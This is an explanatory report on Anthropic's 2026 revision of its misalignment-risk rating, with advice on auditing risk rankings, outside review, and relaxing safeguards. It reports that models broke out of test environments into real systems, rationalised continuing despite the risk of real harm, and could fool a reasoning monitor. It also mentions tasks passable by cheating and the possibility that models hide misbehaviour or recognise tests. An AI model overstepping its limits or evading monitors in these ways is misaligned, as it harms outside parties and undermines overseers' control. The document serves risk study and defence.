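### How Anthropic revised its rating

In 2026, Anthropic found a neglected risk and changed both its estimate of the risk and its work. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

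Anthropic was slow to find the incidents. The earliest of the first three dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, and the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to the office of Rep. Casar. The first search missed a batch of records, which in August turned out to contain a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other incidents as serious.

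Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a drive that began in April, in which about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The company also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Anthropic acknowledges that these efforts overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, even though the models in these tests ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

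Anthropic's tests had a corresponding gap, since they had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. thezvi sees a wider problem in the August Risk Report, whose threat model for misalignment (AI behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions) covers deliberate harm but excludes sloppy work and honest mistakes. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, much of the damage was incidental to the task they were pursuing.

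In that report, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Whether this was enough depends on how much the incidents should raise the estimated chance of catastrophe. Suppose a team had put a 5% chance on its models being reckless and its monitoring poor, and expected an 80% chance of incidents like these within a year if that was true and a 10% chance if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the incidents raise the 5% to about 30%. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 for reckless, poorly monitored models and 1 in 10,000 for others, the team's overall estimate rises from about 1.5 to 3.7 in 10,000.

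So a team can discover that it was badly wrong about its models' behaviour and still have reason to raise its estimated probability of catastrophe by a factor of only about two and a half. Raising the rating by one step is therefore defensible. Nobody can say whether one step was exactly right, because words like "low" don't specify how much the probability must change to reach the next rating. A developer could fix this by assigning a range of probabilities to each word.

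thezvi also supports "low", on the grounds that Anthropic's understanding of its models is too uncertain for anything better. Anthropic itself lists reasons why its rating could be too favourable, among them that models may be better at hiding misbehaviour, or at recognising tests, than it believes.

The evidence also changed after the rating. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models read the evidence in a biased way that let them continue, and that they were willing to risk real harm to finish the task. It called the behaviour more severe than anything it had reported before. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning convinced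 it too.

Other findings were more reassuring. The models stuck to their assigned tasks, did not work together and did not try to hide what they had done. The tests left out Fable 5's classifiers, which would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. In a simulated version of the worst incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model originally involved. The September findings as a whole still make the case for "low" weaker than it was in August, and they were a good reason to reassess the rating before the next scheduled report.

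Anthropic changed its work much more than its rating. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some of its riskier training, and built a classifier that stops a model when it tries to break out of a test. It also asked its partners to verify before each test that the environment is sealed, check that the task has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions rather than descriptions. But it did not slow development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That combination makes sense for a modest rise in estimated risk. Checking a test environment takes so little effort that it would have been worth doing even under the old rating, while a general slowdown needs a much higher estimate to justify it.

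### An audit of the ranking

A team can check its own ranking every few months by looking for the signs in this table.

| Sign | What the team may be neglecting | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Users or journalists keep reporting a harm that no release test covers | Common, less severe harm | Write a test and decide what result would delay a release |
| Reports give a harm only as a percentage of users | Harm that is rare per person but affects many people | Convert it to a number of people |
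| A category has several times the share of incidents that it has of staff time | Documented abuse | Explain the gap in writing or move staff |
| The main safety measure counts only frequent harms | Rare catastrophes | Add precursors, such as outages and blocked attempts |
| The team records near misses but nobody investigates them | Rare catastrophes | Replay them and count the bad endings |
| A harm ranks low because of an empty record, and nobody has tested the monitoring | Abuse that is hard to detect | Plant known cases and measure how many the monitors catch |

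A team should also test its ranking on events it did not use to make the ranking. thezvi makes a similar point about the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic analyses. A company's explanation of how it has dealt with eight listed dangers is little evidence about a danger it didn't think of, unless the eight resemble a sample of problems it had not prepared for. A team could collect the serious incidents that other developers disclosed in the last quarter and check where its own list ranked each one before the disclosures. If several are near the bottom or missing, the team needs to improve its ranking method, not just add those incidents to the list.

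Some events should lead to a new ranking without waiting for the regular audit:

- A new feature changes who can use a capability or how fast, as when X let people edit photographs on a public network.
- People start to use the product for something new, as they did when they turned to ChatGPT for personal advice.
- A safeguard fails or turns out to have a gap, even if nobody has found a victim.
- Another developer discloses a failure that the team's own systems could share.
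- A test shows a model crossing a threshold, or the team can no longer rule it out.

The team should set a deadline for each of these in advance. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is a reasonable standard for responding to a failure at another company. The team should also record what it decided and why, even if the ranking stays the same, so that the next auditors can check the reasoning.

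#### Who should check

The people who built a ranking are poorly placed to notice what it omits, so outsiders should review it. The right reviewer depends on the kind of risk being neglected. Clinicians, fraud investigators and child-protection groups know about harms that a security specialist may never encounter. Somebody should also speak for people who are not customers, since the study of company filings suggests that harms to the general public get the least attention. For rare catastrophes, the reviewer needs technical skill and access to confidential evidence.

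Outside review has already corrected some of Anthropic's reasoning. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that this risk had been low in July but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is useful because an early warning threshold is supposed to prompt preparations while the risk is still low.

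The terms of a review affect how much it is worth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It did not, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only the ones the company finds acceptable. For the November review, Anthropic shared extensive unpublished data. It could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to say whether anything had been removed and whether any findings depended on the removed information. For METR's investigation of the test incidents, Anthropic agreed to let its employees share confidential information with the investigators. A company that wants its ranking checked should offer terms like those in the last two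 cases before it knows what the reviewer will find.

#### When to relax a safeguard

A team that only adds safeguards will eventually have no staff for new risks, and it will burden more and more legitimate users. thezvi generally wants developers to keep their commitments but accepts that they must sometimes loosen a rule, because a developer that could never do so would have to avoid strict rules altogether. Loosening a rule should require stronger reasons when a release is waiting on the decision, since people under a deadline find it easy to believe that a rule doesn't apply.

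A year without incidents is weak evidence for relaxing a safeguard, because the safeguard may have prevented them. The requests it blocks provide better evidence. Suppose a classifier blocks 2 million requests a year, and reviewers find no harmful ones in a random sample of 3,000. By the rule of three, up to 1 in 1,000 blocked requests could still be harmful, so removing the classifier could let through as many as 2,000 harmful requests a year. That may be acceptable for crude phishing emails, which people can write without AI, but not for help with a pandemic pathogen.

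Reviewers also tend to mistake real problems for false alarms. When Anthropic's automated checks flagged flawed training environments, staff sometimes dismissed the flags, and the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. If a team wants to relax a safeguard because of its false alarms, a second group should re-examine a sample of those alarms without knowing what the first group decided.

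Other evidence can justify relaxing a safeguard even if it still blocks real abuse. Another layer may now stop the same attempts, which the team can confirm by running that layer alone on stored requests. The same help may also be freely available from other models, so blocking it protects hardly anyone. A change in the company's finances or launch schedule is not evidence about the risk.

The team should relax the safeguard in steps and decide beforehand what would make it undo a step. During its security drive, Anthropic set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to normal work, and after the summer's incidents it resumed most of its paused training while keeping some high-risk environments closed until somebody had reviewed them. A developer could similarly loosen a classifier for 5% of users and compare their traffic with everyone else's for a month. This works for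 harms that appear quickly and are limited. If a single failure could cause irreversible harm, the team has to test the looser version on stored or simulated requests first, because a trial on real users could cause the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent.
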